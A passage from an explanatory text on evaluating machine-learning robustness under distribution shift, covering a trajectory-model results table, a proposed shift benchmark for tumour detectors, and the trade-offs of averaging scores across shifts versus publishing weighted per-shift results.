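| SceneTransformer | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| Wayformer | 3.10 | 0.92 |
| MTR | 2.51 | 0.99 |

The naive predictor is more stable than three of the four real models because it has little accuracy to lose. Wayformer has the best quality and MTR has the best stability, so which is "more robust" depends on which score is used. Each model was trained only once per split, so small differences may be due to chance.

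A benchmark for tumour detectors could apply these ideas as follows:

| Test set | What changes | What to publish with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing, only new slides from the source hospitals | Accuracy without a shift |
| Tumour frequency | Tumours appear in 2%, 10% or 40% of slides | The frequency in source and target |
| Misleading stain | The stain matches the label in 90%, 50% or 10% of slides | The strength of the association in source and target |
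| New scanner | The images look different from any in the source | How easily a classifier separates source from target |
| New diagnostic criteria | Pathologists relabel the same slides under a new rule | The share of labels that changed |

For every row, the benchmark should also give the score of a model trained on comparable target data. In the last row, no method can succeed from the source slides alone except by luck, so the designer would have to supply a few newly labelled slides or a description of the new rule. The designer should also report how much of this extra information each method used.

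### The cost of losing a single score

A single average across shifts makes progress easy to follow, gives researchers a common goal, and limits their freedom to pick a favourable result. If ten equally good methods compete on eight independent tests, each has a 57% chance of coming first on at least one of them. If a benchmark reported only separate results for each shift, researchers could advertise a win that was due to chance for more than half of the methods.

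But an average also depends on an unstated assumption about how often each shift will occur. Yin and colleagues found that noise training does better than ordinary training on grainy images but worse on foggy ones. If half of the images are grainy and half are foggy, noise training scores about 3 points higher overall. If more than 58% are foggy, ordinary training scores higher. A developer who knows how common fog is locally needs the separate scores to choose between the methods.

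Stanford HAI reports a recommendation from Salaudeen and Koyejo to be wary of averaging across datasets, because it can hide important variation. Navarro and colleagues nevertheless average their results into one quality score and one stability score per model, since they want a standard way to compare models. A benchmark can keep a headline score without losing the detail if it publishes the results for each shift, with their margins of error, and lets users change the weights:

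$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{acc}_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The designer should fix the default weights before seeing any results and explain which deployment they represent. Weights for a hospital might be high for changes in tumour frequency and, if the hospital has no plans to replace its scanners, low for unfamiliar ones. The benchmark should also report the worst result next to the weighted score, because good results on other tests cannot make up for some failures. A detector that misses most tumours after a change of stain is unsafe to use, however accurate it is elsewhere.
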